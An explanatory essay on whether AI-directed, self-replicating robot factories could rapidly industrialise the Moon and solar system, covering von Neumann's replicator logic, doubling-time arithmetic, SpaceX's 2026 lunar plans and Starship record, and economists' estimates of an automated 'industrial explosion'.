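# Self-replicating robot factories and the prospect of rapid space industrialisation

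## What is being claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

A self-replicating system is a set of machines that can together make all or nearly all the parts of another such set. Some technologists and AI forecasters claim that robots directed by advanced AI could build self-replicating factories on the Moon, and that these factories would build more robots and factories. They claim the resulting industry would spread across the solar system, doubling in size at least once a year.

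The prospect of rapid space industrialisation by self-replicating factories involves three claims. The first is that an industry off Earth could expand itself at all, mostly from local materials. The second is that it would grow fast, doubling in months or a few years. The third is that this growth would start within a decade or two.

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, made all of these claims in 2026. In February he wrote on X that SpaceX could potentially build a "self-growing city on the moon" in under ten years (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away*, 2026). In September he predicted that industry on the Moon and Mars would grow much faster than doubling every year until it reached natural limits (Rochefort, *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*, 2026).

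A person can accept some of the three claims, that this growth is possible, fast and near, and reject others, though people tend to argue about them as a package. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, designs a factory meant to grow exponentially on the Moon or Mercury, but also warns that space colonisation may be many decades away and that a fully autonomous version might arrive only after people have settled the solar system. So a person can think this growth possible and fast without thinking it near. It could also be near but slow, as with a lunar plant that opened in 2035 and doubled every thirty years.

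### Von Neumann's machine

In the late 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann began to study whether a machine can reproduce. He faced objections that newcomers still tend to think of. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, lists several. One was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line makes cars but cars cannot make an assembly line. Another was that a machine needs a description of itself to copy itself, and since the description is part of the machine, it has to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

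Von Neumann's way out uses four components, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, label with letters. A constructor, A, builds whatever machine a set of blueprints describes. A copier, B, duplicates blueprints without interpreting them. A controller, C, switches the constructor and the copier on in turn. Then there are the blueprints themselves, f(A + B + C), which describe the constructor, the copier and the controller and nothing else. The complete machine is

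(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C).

To reproduce the machine, C first starts B, which copies the blueprints. C then starts A, which reads the blueprints, builds a new A, B and C, and attaches the copied blueprints to them, completing a second machine.

The machine uses the blueprints twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as data to copy. The blueprints therefore don't have to describe themselves, which would lead to an infinite regress. Biologists later found that living cells work in much the same way. Ribosomes build proteins by following the genetic instructions, while the enzyme DNA polymerase copies those instructions without carrying them out.

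If a designer adds another machine, D, to the blueprints, the original builds a D along with each copy of itself. This makes self-replication useful to industry, since a device that could only copy itself would be worth very little.

This settles the logic but not the engineering. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, described von Neumann's physical version as a machine floating on a lake among an endless supply of girders, switches, cutters, welders and artificial hands. The machine senses which part has bumped into it, keeps the ones it needs and joins them together. Von Neumann ignored force and energy in this version, as Freitas and Merkle note, and he died in 1957 without having fully designed it. He also gave his machines no way of maintaining themselves, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work. The version he did work out rigorously exists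 only as patterns on an abstract grid of squares. Burks, who edited and completed von Neumann's book on the subject, thought the floating machine was too remote from real physics and mechanics to be worth working out in detail.

The biggest difference between the lake and a real factory is that the lake's parts are free. In an extreme example from Freitas and Gilbreath, a robot can easily "reproduce" if it only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The significance of a claim that robots will soon build robots therefore depends on where the parts come from. Musk claimed in February 2026 that Optimus, the humanoid robot made by his car company Tesla, would be the world's first von Neumann machine, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). An Optimus that assembled another Optimus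 from delivered motors, chips and batteries would be useful, but it would be much more like the fuse-inserting robot than a machine that starts from ore.

The ambition to have robots build robots is not new. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a plant where industrial robots would make other industrial robots, with only 100 supervisory staff. Such a plant still buys its steel, electronics and electricity from other suppliers.

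### One machine that copies itself, or a factory that grows

Engineers who tried to turn von Neumann's idea into hardware arrived at two quite different designs, which Freitas and Merkle call unit replication and unit growth. In unit replication, a single independent machine takes material from its surroundings and makes a complete copy of itself, and both machines can then do the same, much as bacteria do. In unit growth, a population of specialised devices can collectively make every component of every device in the population, although none can copy itself. For example, a furnace cannot make another furnace on its own, but a furnace, a rolling mill, a lathe, a crane and a few hundred other machines working together perhaps can.

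Almost all serious proposals for industry off Earth use unit growth, including the factory Freitas and Zachary described, which expands outwards from its landing site until it reaches a chosen size. Designers favour unit growth because it lets them spread abilities, from smelting to electronics, across many machines, improve them separately, and ship in whatever the factory cannot yet make. Unit replication requires every machine to have all of those abilities.

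The distinction also changes what "doubling" means. Shubov states that a factory doubles when its mass, power output and production of machines double, even if it hasn't made an exact replica of itself. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, writes about machines that copy themselves, but each of these machines is a general-purpose automated factory with supporting robots.

### Seed, closure and doubling time

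Three ideas matter most in this debate. The seed is the first equipment sent from Earth, from which everything else grows. Closure is the share of its own mass, parts, energy and control that the system can supply. Doubling time is how long the industry takes to double its stock of machines and factories.

Under the strict definition of closure in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a fully closed factory must make all its own components and every tool needed to make them. Earth's industry as a whole does this, with the help of billions of people. The hard part is doing it with a factory that a rocket can carry. In a proposal quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the key question for the entire approach is whether a robotic factory can be small enough to ship to the Moon and still complete enough to replicate using only local resources.

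A lunar factory might produce nearly all of its own mass and still depend on human operators on Earth to steer its robots, an arrangement called teleoperation. Freitas and Merkle expected early systems to work this way and later ones to control more of their own operations.

If the doubling time stays constant, growth follows a simple formula:

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here M₀ is the mass of the seed, T is the doubling time and M(t) is the mass of the industry after time t. The time to reach a target mass M is therefore T × log₂(M/M₀), the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings.

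Growing from a 100-tonne seed to a million tonnes of industry is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes about 13.3 doublings. That is about 13 years at one doubling a year, or about 66 years at one doubling every five years. The table shows what happens with lighter and heavier seeds.

| Seed | Doublings to reach 1 million tonnes | Doubling time 6 months | Doubling time 1 year | Doubling time 5 years |
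|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 16.6 | 8 years | 17 years | 83 years |
| 100 tonnes | 13.3 | 7 years | 13 years | 66 years |
| 1,000 tonnes | 10.0 | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Making the seed ten times heavier saves 3.3 doublings, whatever the target, but making the doubling time, T, five times longer makes the whole wait five times longer. To reach a million tonnes in 13 years with a five-year doubling time, the seed would have to weigh nearly 160,000 tonnes, about 1,600 times as much as the seed that doubles yearly. The wait therefore depends far more on T than on the size of the seed, and anyone who gives a date for a giant space industry has assumed a value for T, even if they don't state it.

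The doubling time assumed in a projection can be shorter than the time per generation. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* (2017), Ellery calculated that a single self-replicating machine on the Moon would lead to about a million units within six years, at six months per generation. If the population doubled each generation, twelve generations would give only 4,096 units. Ellery gets the larger number because each machine makes two copies per generation and keeps working, so the population triples every six months, which is a doubling time of under four months.

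Seed size still matters, for reasons the formula leaves out. A seed has to be big enough to contain all the necessary processes, and somebody has to pay to land it. The usual figure of 100 tonnes goes back to the 1980 NASA study. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the study's members chose it partly because it seemed like a load NASA could plausibly deliver.

The formula also assumes that nothing has to come from Earth. If the factory makes 99% of its own mass (99% closure) and imports the rest, it will need about 10,000 tonnes of imports to grow from 100 tonnes to a million, a hundred times the mass of the initial factory. At 90% closure it will need about 100,000 tonnes. Whether that is tolerable depends on launch prices and on what has to be imported.

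Wear also slows growth. Freitas and Zachary list repair separately from growth because it takes effort without making the system larger. A factory that makes 15% of its own mass each year will double in about five years if nothing breaks. If a tenth of its machines wear out each year, doubling takes about fourteen years. Making products for customers slows growth further, because material used in a satellite can't be used to build a new furnace.

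No doubling time lasts forever. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would outweigh the Moon in about 60 years. Shubov estimates that around 50 doublings would turn a factory into a civilisation of habitats surrounding the Sun, with 10¹⁹ tons of structure and machinery. Musk acknowledges the same point in his phrase about natural limits. The dispute is over whether the doubling time T could be around a year during the first ten or fifteen doublings, when the industry is still small and nearly everything about it is new.

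### What the Moon has, and what it lacks

The Moon has no clouds or air to block sunlight. *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun*, an investor newsletter, points to ridges near the south pole with continuous sunlight, close to permanently shadowed craters that hold ice. Over most of the surface, though, night lasts about two weeks. The ground is covered in regolith, loose dust and broken rock that contains oxygen, silicon and several useful metals. Gravity is a sixth of Earth's, so launching a satellite takes much less fuel.

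The Moon is also close. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to get there, so an operator on Earth sees the result of a command a little under three seconds after sending it. This delay is awkward but workable for slow tasks. For Mars, the delay is minutes. Shubov therefore expects people at computers on Earth to run a lunar factory, while factories on Mars, Mercury or the asteroids would need astronauts on site.

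Ellery's table of lunar substitutes shows much of what the Moon lacks. It lists vacuum tubes in place of silicon chips, nickel wiring in place of copper, electromagnets in place of rare-earth permanent magnets, and silicones in place of rubber and oil-based plastics, with a note to use as little plastic and water as possible. Ellery is optimistic, concluding that the Moon has almost all the extractable resources a self-replicating machine requires. But a reader could also take the table as evidence that lunar industry would be limited to the electronics of the 1940s. The Moon also lacks things that people on Earth don't usually count as part of a factory, such as air to carry off heat and nearby suppliers of spare parts.

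### The four positions

SpaceX says robots will largely staff satellite factories on the Moon, and Musk told investors in August 2026 that this will happen "faster than you think", according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. The economic argument is that once AI and robots can do all the work of making more robots, human labour stops limiting growth, and the whole economy could double about every year. Space engineers propose building up more gradually by landing a small seed factory, importing the difficult parts, and raising closure (the share of its own needs that the local industry can meet) over time. Sceptics answer that a factory depends on the whole industry behind it, which nobody can pack into a seed.

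## SpaceX's case: robot-run factories on the Moon within about a decade

Until early 2026, SpaceX's goal was Mars. In a May 2025 talk at the company's Texas launch site, Musk said he planned to send the first Starships to Mars as soon as 2026, with 500 landers to follow in 2033. (Starship is a giant rocket that SpaceX has been test-flying since 2023 and that is meant to be fully reusable.) He mentioned a Moon base only as one of the "cool things" the company could do along the way, according to The Space Review's *Musk’s Moon mania*.

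Nine months later, on 8 February 2026, Musk posted that SpaceX had already switched its focus from Mars to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He said this could take less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than 20.

The reason he gave was speed. Ships can leave for Mars only once every 26 months and take six months to get there, while they can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days. If something failed on the Moon, engineers could send a fix within weeks. That is a good reason, but as The Space Review points out, it has always been true, and it had never persuaded SpaceX before. The new factor was AI. SpaceX had just bought Musk's AI company, xAI, and had asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres in orbit.

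### What Musk and SpaceX have announced

The lunar factory first appeared in the memo announcing the xAI purchase, a few days before the Super Bowl post. Musk wrote that factories on the Moon could make satellites from lunar material, and that a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that throws cargo off the Moon without rockets, could launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts (trillion watts) of AI satellites a year. All the world's power stations together produce about 3.5 terawatts on average, so the launches would add at least 140 times that every year.

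He then made the same pitch to xAI's staff, telling them that by launching from Earth the company could add 100 to 200 gigawatts of AI computing a year and eventually a terawatt, but that going beyond a "mere terawatt" would require the Moon. Quartz asked what a "factory on the moon" would be. It could be a small shed where robots assemble imported parts, or it could be a whole supply chain that mines, refines, manufactures and repairs, and only the supply chain could become a self-growing industry.

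In March, Musk presented Terafab, a chip plant in Austin, Texas, that Tesla and SpaceX would run together and that would eventually make a terawatt's worth of chips a year. The talk included an animation of satellites leaving the Moon but gave no timeline for the plant or its output, Carlson and Grush (2026) reported in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*. Musk said he wanted us to "live long enough to see" the mass driver, which suggests he may not expect it within a few years.

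SpaceX's most careful account is in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 1 June, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The plan starts with cargo landings, followed by crewed missions and then a steady flow of people and goods. Machines on the surface would mine and process lunar material to make solar power equipment, water and fuel. Factories for AI satellites would follow, with a mass driver to launch the satellites. SpaceX expects to make most of each satellite's mass from lunar material and to ship in the chips and other light parts.

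Musk returned to the subject on 4 August, during SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company (Wall 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). He said SpaceX would land "a lot of tonnage" on the Moon and build factories there, and that "the robots will be helpful with that". Robots would scale up lunar manufacturing until it could build the mass driver. With lunar factories also making solar panels and radiators (the panels that shed a satellite's heat), Musk thought SpaceX could probably reach "1,000 times the economy of Earth in terms of intelligence launched to space", and maybe a million times. This claim is about computing power, and he didn't explain how to compare that with an economy.

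He also gave no details about the robots. Wall presumes he meant Optimus.

SpaceX's June filing describes lunar factories that make satellites, but not factories that make more factories. The idea that the industry would multiply itself comes from Musk's own remarks about a "self-growing" city, von Neumann machines and growth faster than doubling every year.

### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from electricity. SpaceX believes that demand for AI is outrunning the power supply on Earth, and that solar panels in space can collect more than five times as much energy per unit of area, because they get near-constant sunlight with no air in the way. If so, data centres should move into orbit. (Whether they would be cheaper there is a separate dispute.)

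The next step is cheap heavy launch. SpaceX has designed the current version of Starship to carry 100 tonnes to orbit, with both stages returning for reuse. It expects its AI satellites to provide about 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, so adding 100 gigawatts a year means launching a million tonnes a year, or 10,000 full Starship launches. SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes in 2025.

At the same 100 kilowatts per tonne, a terawatt of satellites weighs 10 million tonnes. That is also the most Musk expects Starship ever to launch in a year, according to Scientific American. So by his own figures, his "mere terawatt" is roughly the annual limit for launches from Earth.

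To go further, SpaceX would need to make the heavy parts somewhere that is easier to leave. Launching material from the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to launch it from Earth, according to Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer who now runs the rover company Astrolab. In *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026), Matthews says that nobody planning industry on the Moon imagines a human workforce, because it would be too expensive and dangerous. The factories would arrive in pieces, and robots would assemble them.

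The robots would then make the bulky, relatively simple parts, mainly solar panels, radiators and structure. Chips weigh little, so it makes sense to keep making them on Earth. The mass driver would launch the finished satellites into space without burning propellant.

Each step follows reasonably well from the one before. The trouble starts when the figures are multiplied out.

At 100 kilowatts per tonne, 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year would weigh 5 to 10 billion tonnes. The world makes a little under 2 billion tonnes of steel a year. If the chips and other imported parts were only 1% of each satellite's mass, SpaceX would have to ship 50 to 100 million tonnes of them to the Moon every year. That is five to ten times the most Musk expects Starship to lift into Earth orbit, let alone land on the Moon.

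Lighter satellites would ease that problem, but they wouldn't reduce the number of chips needed. Terafab's long-term goal is one terawatt of chips a year, and SpaceX hasn't settled the plant's details. Five hundred terawatts of satellites need 500 terawatts of chips, wherever the solar panels are made. A lunar factory that depends on imported chips can't launch more computing power than the chip plants on Earth can supply.

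Under SpaceX's filing, the chips would come from Earth, so the huge numbers require much higher closure than the published plan provides. Chip plants may eventually move to the Moon too, but they are among the hardest factories to build anywhere. A lunar plant making panels and frames for a few gigawatts of satellites a year would avoid this problem, but it would fall far short of 1,000 times the economy of Earth.

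### Announced, funded, contracted and built

In the June filing, SpaceX said it expected to launch its next Starlink internet satellites on Starship in the second half of 2026, its next mobile-phone satellites in 2027, and its first AI satellites "as early as 2028".

The passage on the lunar economy gives no dates, no budget or mission design for a factory, and no estimate of how much equipment would have to land before production could start. The Space Review had noted in February that Musk had given no schedule in any filing, memo or presentation, apart from the line about a city in under ten years. His "faster than you think" in August gave no date either. The ten-year figure for the Moon therefore rests on a social media post, where it is qualified with "potentially".

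SpaceX's spending on the Moon plan is going into the rocket. It has spent over $15 billion on Starship, including about $3 billion on research and development in 2025. The division that covers launches, Starship and all the lunar plans lost $542 million in the second quarter of 2026. The company's largest investments are in AI, though. Of the $10.1 billion it spent on buildings and equipment in the first quarter, $7.7 billion went to its AI business, whose data centres are all on Earth. SpaceX's finance chief did say, before the share sale, that the proceeds would let the company build a Moon base.

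Musk also has a personal incentive. About 302 million of his restricted shares vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and completes data centres off Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. By the arithmetic above, that is about a billion tonnes of satellites a year. Another billion shares depend on a Mars colony of a million people. So the board takes these goals seriously enough to write them into his pay deal, although the shares cost shareholders nothing if the goals are never met.

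NASA, the main outside source of money, wants a permanent Moon base where astronauts can live and do research, rather than robot-run factories. It has committed an additional $20 billion to the base over seven years. On 7 November 2026 it chose eight companies, including SpaceX, Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin, to compete for up to $10 billion of contracts to deliver equipment to the Moon over the next decade, according to Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (2026). That maximum covers all eight companies together, and selection gives SpaceX only the right to bid. NASA also awarded $1.3 billion to Blue Origin, Impulse Space and Arrow Science and Technology for separate work on communications, cargo and survey drones. SpaceX got a 2028 Starship launch carrying satellites that will test communications for the base.

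None of these awards pays for a factory, but they could help SpaceX a great deal, since a lunar factory needs the same transport, electricity and radio links as an outpost. However, NASA plans to build up those systems between 2029 and 2032. If SpaceX waited for them, it would have perhaps four to seven years left to grow a city before Musk's ten years ran out in early 2036.

The table sets out how far each part of the plan had got by late 2026.

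| Part of the plan | Date SpaceX or Musk has given | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starship carrying satellites to orbit | Second half of 2026 | First orbital flight in September |
| Catching both stages for reuse | Attempt planned for November 2026 | Booster exploded on splashdown |
| Refuelling one Starship from another in orbit | Needed before any lunar landing | Not done as of mid-November |
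| Uncrewed Starship landing on the Moon | March 2027 | Not attempted |
| AI satellites built on Earth | As early as 2028 | In design |
| Terafab chip plant | None | General agreement with Tesla, projects still to be negotiated |
| Factory on the Moon | None for the factory; "less than 10 years" for the city | Announced |
| Mass driver | None | Announced |

### Where Starship stands

The whole plan depends on Starship. The rocket had its best year so far in 2026, but none of the four Starship boosters SpaceX launched that year is known to have come back in a reusable state.

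Flight 12, on 22 May, was the first flight of the larger third version of the rocket. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early on the way up, and others failed to run properly when the booster tried to fly back, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). The US aviation regulator classed the flight as a mishap, which meant SpaceX had to investigate before flying again.

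Flight 13 followed on 24 July. The booster reached its target in the sea but struck the water hard, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026). The upper stage released 20 Starlink satellites and splashed down, then briefly caught fire in the water.

On 28 September, Flight 14 became the first Starship to reach orbit, after 13 suborbital tests. The plan was to release 26 Starlink satellites and circle the Earth six times (Kite, 2026, *Starship lifts off from South Texas on first attempt to circle Earth*). But the ship splashed down north of Hawaii after three hours (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii*), long enough for about two orbits.

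On 13 November SpaceX attempted full reuse with Flight 15, a 22-hour mission on which it planned to catch both stages at the launch pad (CBS News, *SpaceX launches milestone Starship flight to demonstrate full reusability of orbit-class rocket*). SpaceX had caught boosters with its launch tower's arms before, but it had never brought both stages back to the launch site on one flight. This time the booster exploded on splashdown (Barker, 2026, *SpaceX Starship blasts off from Texas as Super Heavy rocket explodes*).

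Reuse matters for cost, but refuelling is an even more basic requirement for reaching the Moon. A Starship uses most of its propellant getting into orbit, so other Starships must refill it there before it can go any further. SpaceX's filing describes refuelling as necessary for its lunar goals and lists the difficulties: moving extremely cold liquids between ships in weightlessness, settling the liquid at the right end of the tank, and stopping it from boiling away.

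SpaceX can't have done a ship-to-ship transfer by mid-November, because that needs two Starships in orbit at once. No Starship had gone into orbit before Flight 14, and that flight's ship was already down when Flight 15 took off.

That makes the lunar landing date look very doubtful. Early in 2026 SpaceX was aiming to land an uncrewed Starship on the Moon in March 2027. It would have to demonstrate refuelling, launch enough tankers to fill a lander, and then land it, all in the four and a half months after Flight 15. Its 2026 flights were between six and ten weeks apart. At that pace it would fly two or three more times by the end of March, and a single lander needs more tanker flights than that. The White House wants astronauts on the Moon by 2028, and SpaceX is one of the companies building a lander for them, so the company is under pressure to speed up.

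Starship may still work. Going from a booster with failing engines to a first orbital flight in four months is quick for the rocket industry. But the lunar factory needs a rocket that routinely lands heavy cargo on the Moon, and as of December 2026 Starship has only just started reaching orbit.

### SpaceX's record on dates

Musk's supporters have a strong argument in SpaceX's record. Jim Cantrell, the company's first vice president of business development, recalls that Musk proposed building a rocket from scratch as the two flew home from Moscow about 25 years ago. Cantrell thought he had lost his mind. In 2008 SpaceX became the first private company to put a liquid-fuelled rocket into orbit. It landed a booster in 2015, reused one in 2017, and flew astronauts in 2020. By March 2026 it had launched a single booster 34 times, and its Starlink network had about 9,600 satellites and 10.3 million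 subscribers. Since 2023 it has launched over 80% of the mass the world has sent into orbit.

Many of these looked unlikely when SpaceX started on them, so Musk can fairly say that "it sounds crazy" is a poor argument against the lunar factory.

Musk's dates have been less reliable. As late as May 2025, he planned to send Starships to Mars in 2026, but Starship spent that year trying to reach Earth orbit and return. In 2018, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company couldn't go public until it was flying regularly to Mars, but it went public in June 2026, before any Starship had flown there. The 2025 plan had 500 landers arriving on Mars in 2033. Musk now expects only to begin building a city there in five to seven years, between 2031 and 2033.

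SpaceX may change or drop a forecast for a decade away within the year, but its forecasts for events a few months away are off by only weeks. In early August 2026 it expected Flight 14 by the end of that month, and the flight took place on 28 September. In June the company expected Starship to start carrying payloads to orbit before the end of the year, and Flight 14 launched with satellites aboard.

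Ryan Westerdahl, who spent nearly a decade as an engineer at SpaceX and now runs the satellite company Turion Space, told Gerut that Musk is "usually off by a few years". He described a typical Musk timeline as one that Musk thinks is achievable and that engineers haven't yet convinced him is impossible. By that description, the date is a lower bound, the time the job would take if nothing went wrong, and a best guess would be later.

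I doubt that we can predict the city's date by using Westerdahl's rule to add a few years to "less than ten", which would put it around 2040. The "few years" comes from SpaceX's experience with rockets and satellites, and the company knew roughly what a working rocket looked like before it built one. Nobody has ever run a factory on the Moon, so there is no record from which to estimate how late one would be.

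Musk has also set an earlier date, for AI computing in space. In February 2026 he estimated that space would be the cheapest place for it within two to three years, or by early 2029 at the latest. SpaceX expects to launch its first AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest. For his estimate to hold, computing in space would have to become cheaper than in any data centre on Earth within about a year of the first launch.

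Launch capacity has further to go. SpaceX launched 1,210 tonnes in 2023, 1,699 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025, growth of 30 to 40% a year. At that rate it would reach a million tonnes a year in about 20 years. SpaceX is counting on Starship to speed up this growth, and it may well do so, since one Starship should carry more than four times as much as a Falcon 9. But the lunar plan needs growth to become much faster, and soon.

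### What the critics say

Robert Zubrin, who has campaigned for decades to settle Mars, called Musk's announcement of the move to the Moon "nonsense". He argued that the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city, that propulsion constraints count against it, and that data centres there or in orbit probably can't compete with those on Earth. He thinks the attempt could end in financial disaster for Musk. Zubrin is hardly neutral, but his claims about materials and costs can be checked.

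Musk replies that the Moon is faster and that SpaceX will still start on Mars in five to seven years. He has since suggested that going to the Moon first could even speed up the Mars city. This answers the complaint that he has abandoned Mars, but not the complaint about resources, because being able to visit the Moon every ten days doesn't change what resources it has.

SpaceX warned investors that its plans for industry in orbit, on the Moon and beyond rely on "unproven technologies, and may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters. As Reuters notes, US law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits. Even a company that fully believed in its lunar factory would have to include a similar warning, so Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* goes too far in treating it as a confession. The missing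 schedule and budget are better evidence of doubt, because SpaceX was free to include them and did include dates for its nearer-term projects.

Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, is more favourable. He told Scientific American that lunar manufacturing isn't ludicrous, and that it probably makes economic sense because satellites need less fuel to leave the Moon. His conclusion is more plausible than his reasoning, which treats fuel as the most expensive part of a launch. Other costs are larger today, and SpaceX hopes that reuse will eventually bring the total down to about the cost of fuel. If it succeeds, the rocket needed to build a lunar factory will also make launching from Earth much cheaper. There will then be less to gain from building on the Moon, at least until SpaceX wants more satellites than it can launch from Earth.

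Several of the people Gerut interviewed think the factory is feasible but hard. Matthews points to abrasive dust that clings to solar panels and temperatures that swing from about minus 300 degrees Fahrenheit to above boiling. Cantrell says the two-week night will require nuclear power. Both used to work at SpaceX and run space companies, so they have reasons to be optimistic. Cantrell calls the plan "pure insanity" but expects Musk to do it anyway. He thinks it would be immensely profitable in the long run, though he wonders whether he will live to see it.

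## The economic case: an automated economy could double about every year

SpaceX has published no estimate of how long one factory would take to make another. Several researchers who study advanced AI have estimated this for Earth rather than the Moon, and conclude that an industry run entirely by robots could double about once a year.

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a country can build more machines but can't manufacture the people to run them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, he writes, and most of the rest goes into replacing worn-out buildings and machines. Extra factories would be no use without people to staff them. If robots could do the work, factories could make their own workers. Owners could then put their output into more robots and factories,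 and growth would compound.

This depends on AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such an AI could also control robots. The robots must be cheap too, and he expects them to be because a humanoid robot uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. A robot that cost $30,000 and did work worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks.

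### Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this kind of growth an "industrial explosion" in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They expect the explosion to happen in three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. They would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would coach them and reorganise their factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this could bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. They multiply a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs. The tripling looks generous. In his own later work, Binder counted only about a third of the productivity gap between plants as something AI could close,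 because the rest comes from things like location and pricing.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the factories multiply by unit growth, as in most space engineers' designs. In the third stage, machines would shrink to microscopic size and multiply in days or weeks.

The one-year doubling time belongs to the start of the second stage, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. If a $1 billion factory produces $1 billion of value a year, it can pay for a second factory in a year. Davidson and Hadshar write that US manufacturers produced $2.6bn of value in 2022 using $5.4bn of physical capital. Both figures should be in trillions. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2024) series gives $2,684 billion of value added by manufacturing in 2022. CEIC's *United States NIPA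 2023*, which reproduces the official statistics on fixed assets, gives $5,464 billion of capital. The same slip in both numbers leaves the ratio alone:

2,684 / 5,464 ≈ 0.49 a year

Manufacturers take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. If they continuously reinvested all of that value, the new factories would help build the next ones, and their capital would double in about 17 months, before allowing for wear.

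Davidson and Hadshar adjust the estimated doubling time from two years to one. They lengthen it because complex factories often take more than a year to build and robot labour would cost something, and shorten it because robots can work at night. They then suggest that very capable AI managers could cut it by a factor of two to four. This last adjustment accounts for most of the reduction and has the least evidence behind it.

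A deeper problem with the ratio is that most manufacturers don't make factories. In CEIC's figures for 2022, chemical companies held 27% of manufacturing's capital and machinery makers only 6%. A growing industry also needs mines, power stations and builders, whose capital isn't counted in the $5.5 trillion.

The second estimate starts from the cost and output of a robot. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and was twice as productive per hour, would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar don't accept that figure, because the $100,000 assumes that the robot maker spreads the cost of its factory over many years, and an industry doubling every few months would have to pay for new factories almost at once. They find that this problem goes away at a doubling time of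 about two years, because they calculate that the robots would do six times as much work in that time as in five months. The correct multiple is 4.8, so the margin is thinner than they think. Cheap AI engineers and managers might then halve the cost of a robot, which brings their estimate down to about a year.

The paper's main text puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix concludes "a few years, rather than months or decades". The appendix's estimate is closer to the historical evidence the paper cites. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

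Production of humanoid robots has grown faster, doubling every six months between 2022 and 2025 according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, but it had only reached about 16,000 robots a year. Production of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, was doubling every eight years. All of these products grew by drawing parts, electricity and workers from a much larger economy, whereas a self-replicating industry has to grow its suppliers as well.

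### Learning curves and animals

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doubling time to shrink. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, a pattern called a learning curve. Across the whole economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve. If robots followed that curve, their growth rate would double after every three doublings.

If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots would then become infinite within six years, which is impossible. Something must stop the acceleration, but it is unclear how fast the industry would be growing by then.

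Davidson and Hadshar think robot industry could eventually double in days or weeks, because animal populations can. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and those of rats, which are stronger and cleverer, in about six weeks. They also estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times the number of humanoids built so far. That leaves room for enough growth that even a slow learning curve would bring the doubling time down to a few days.

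The animals are weak evidence, however. A rat eats food that plants have already made, much as von Neumann's machine on the lake found its parts floating past, and it doesn't have to build a mine, a refinery or a power station. The learning curves are better evidence, but they describe costs in industries with human engineers and established suppliers. Davidson and Hadshar admit that if one important kind of machinery improved more slowly, it could hold back the rest.

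### Binder's growth rate

Binder replaced these rough ratios with a full set of accounts in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output in more capital. The rate is named after John von Neumann, who also designed the self-reproducing machine.

For an economy that makes only one kind of good, the formula is

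g = (1 − a)/k − d

Here g is the growth rate, a is the share of output that production uses up, k is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose $100 of machines make $100 of goods a year, so k is 1. Production uses up $40 of those goods as materials and fuel, and replacing worn machines takes another $10. That leaves $50 to add to the original $100, so g is 0.5 a year. The doubling time is 0.69/g, or about 17 months.

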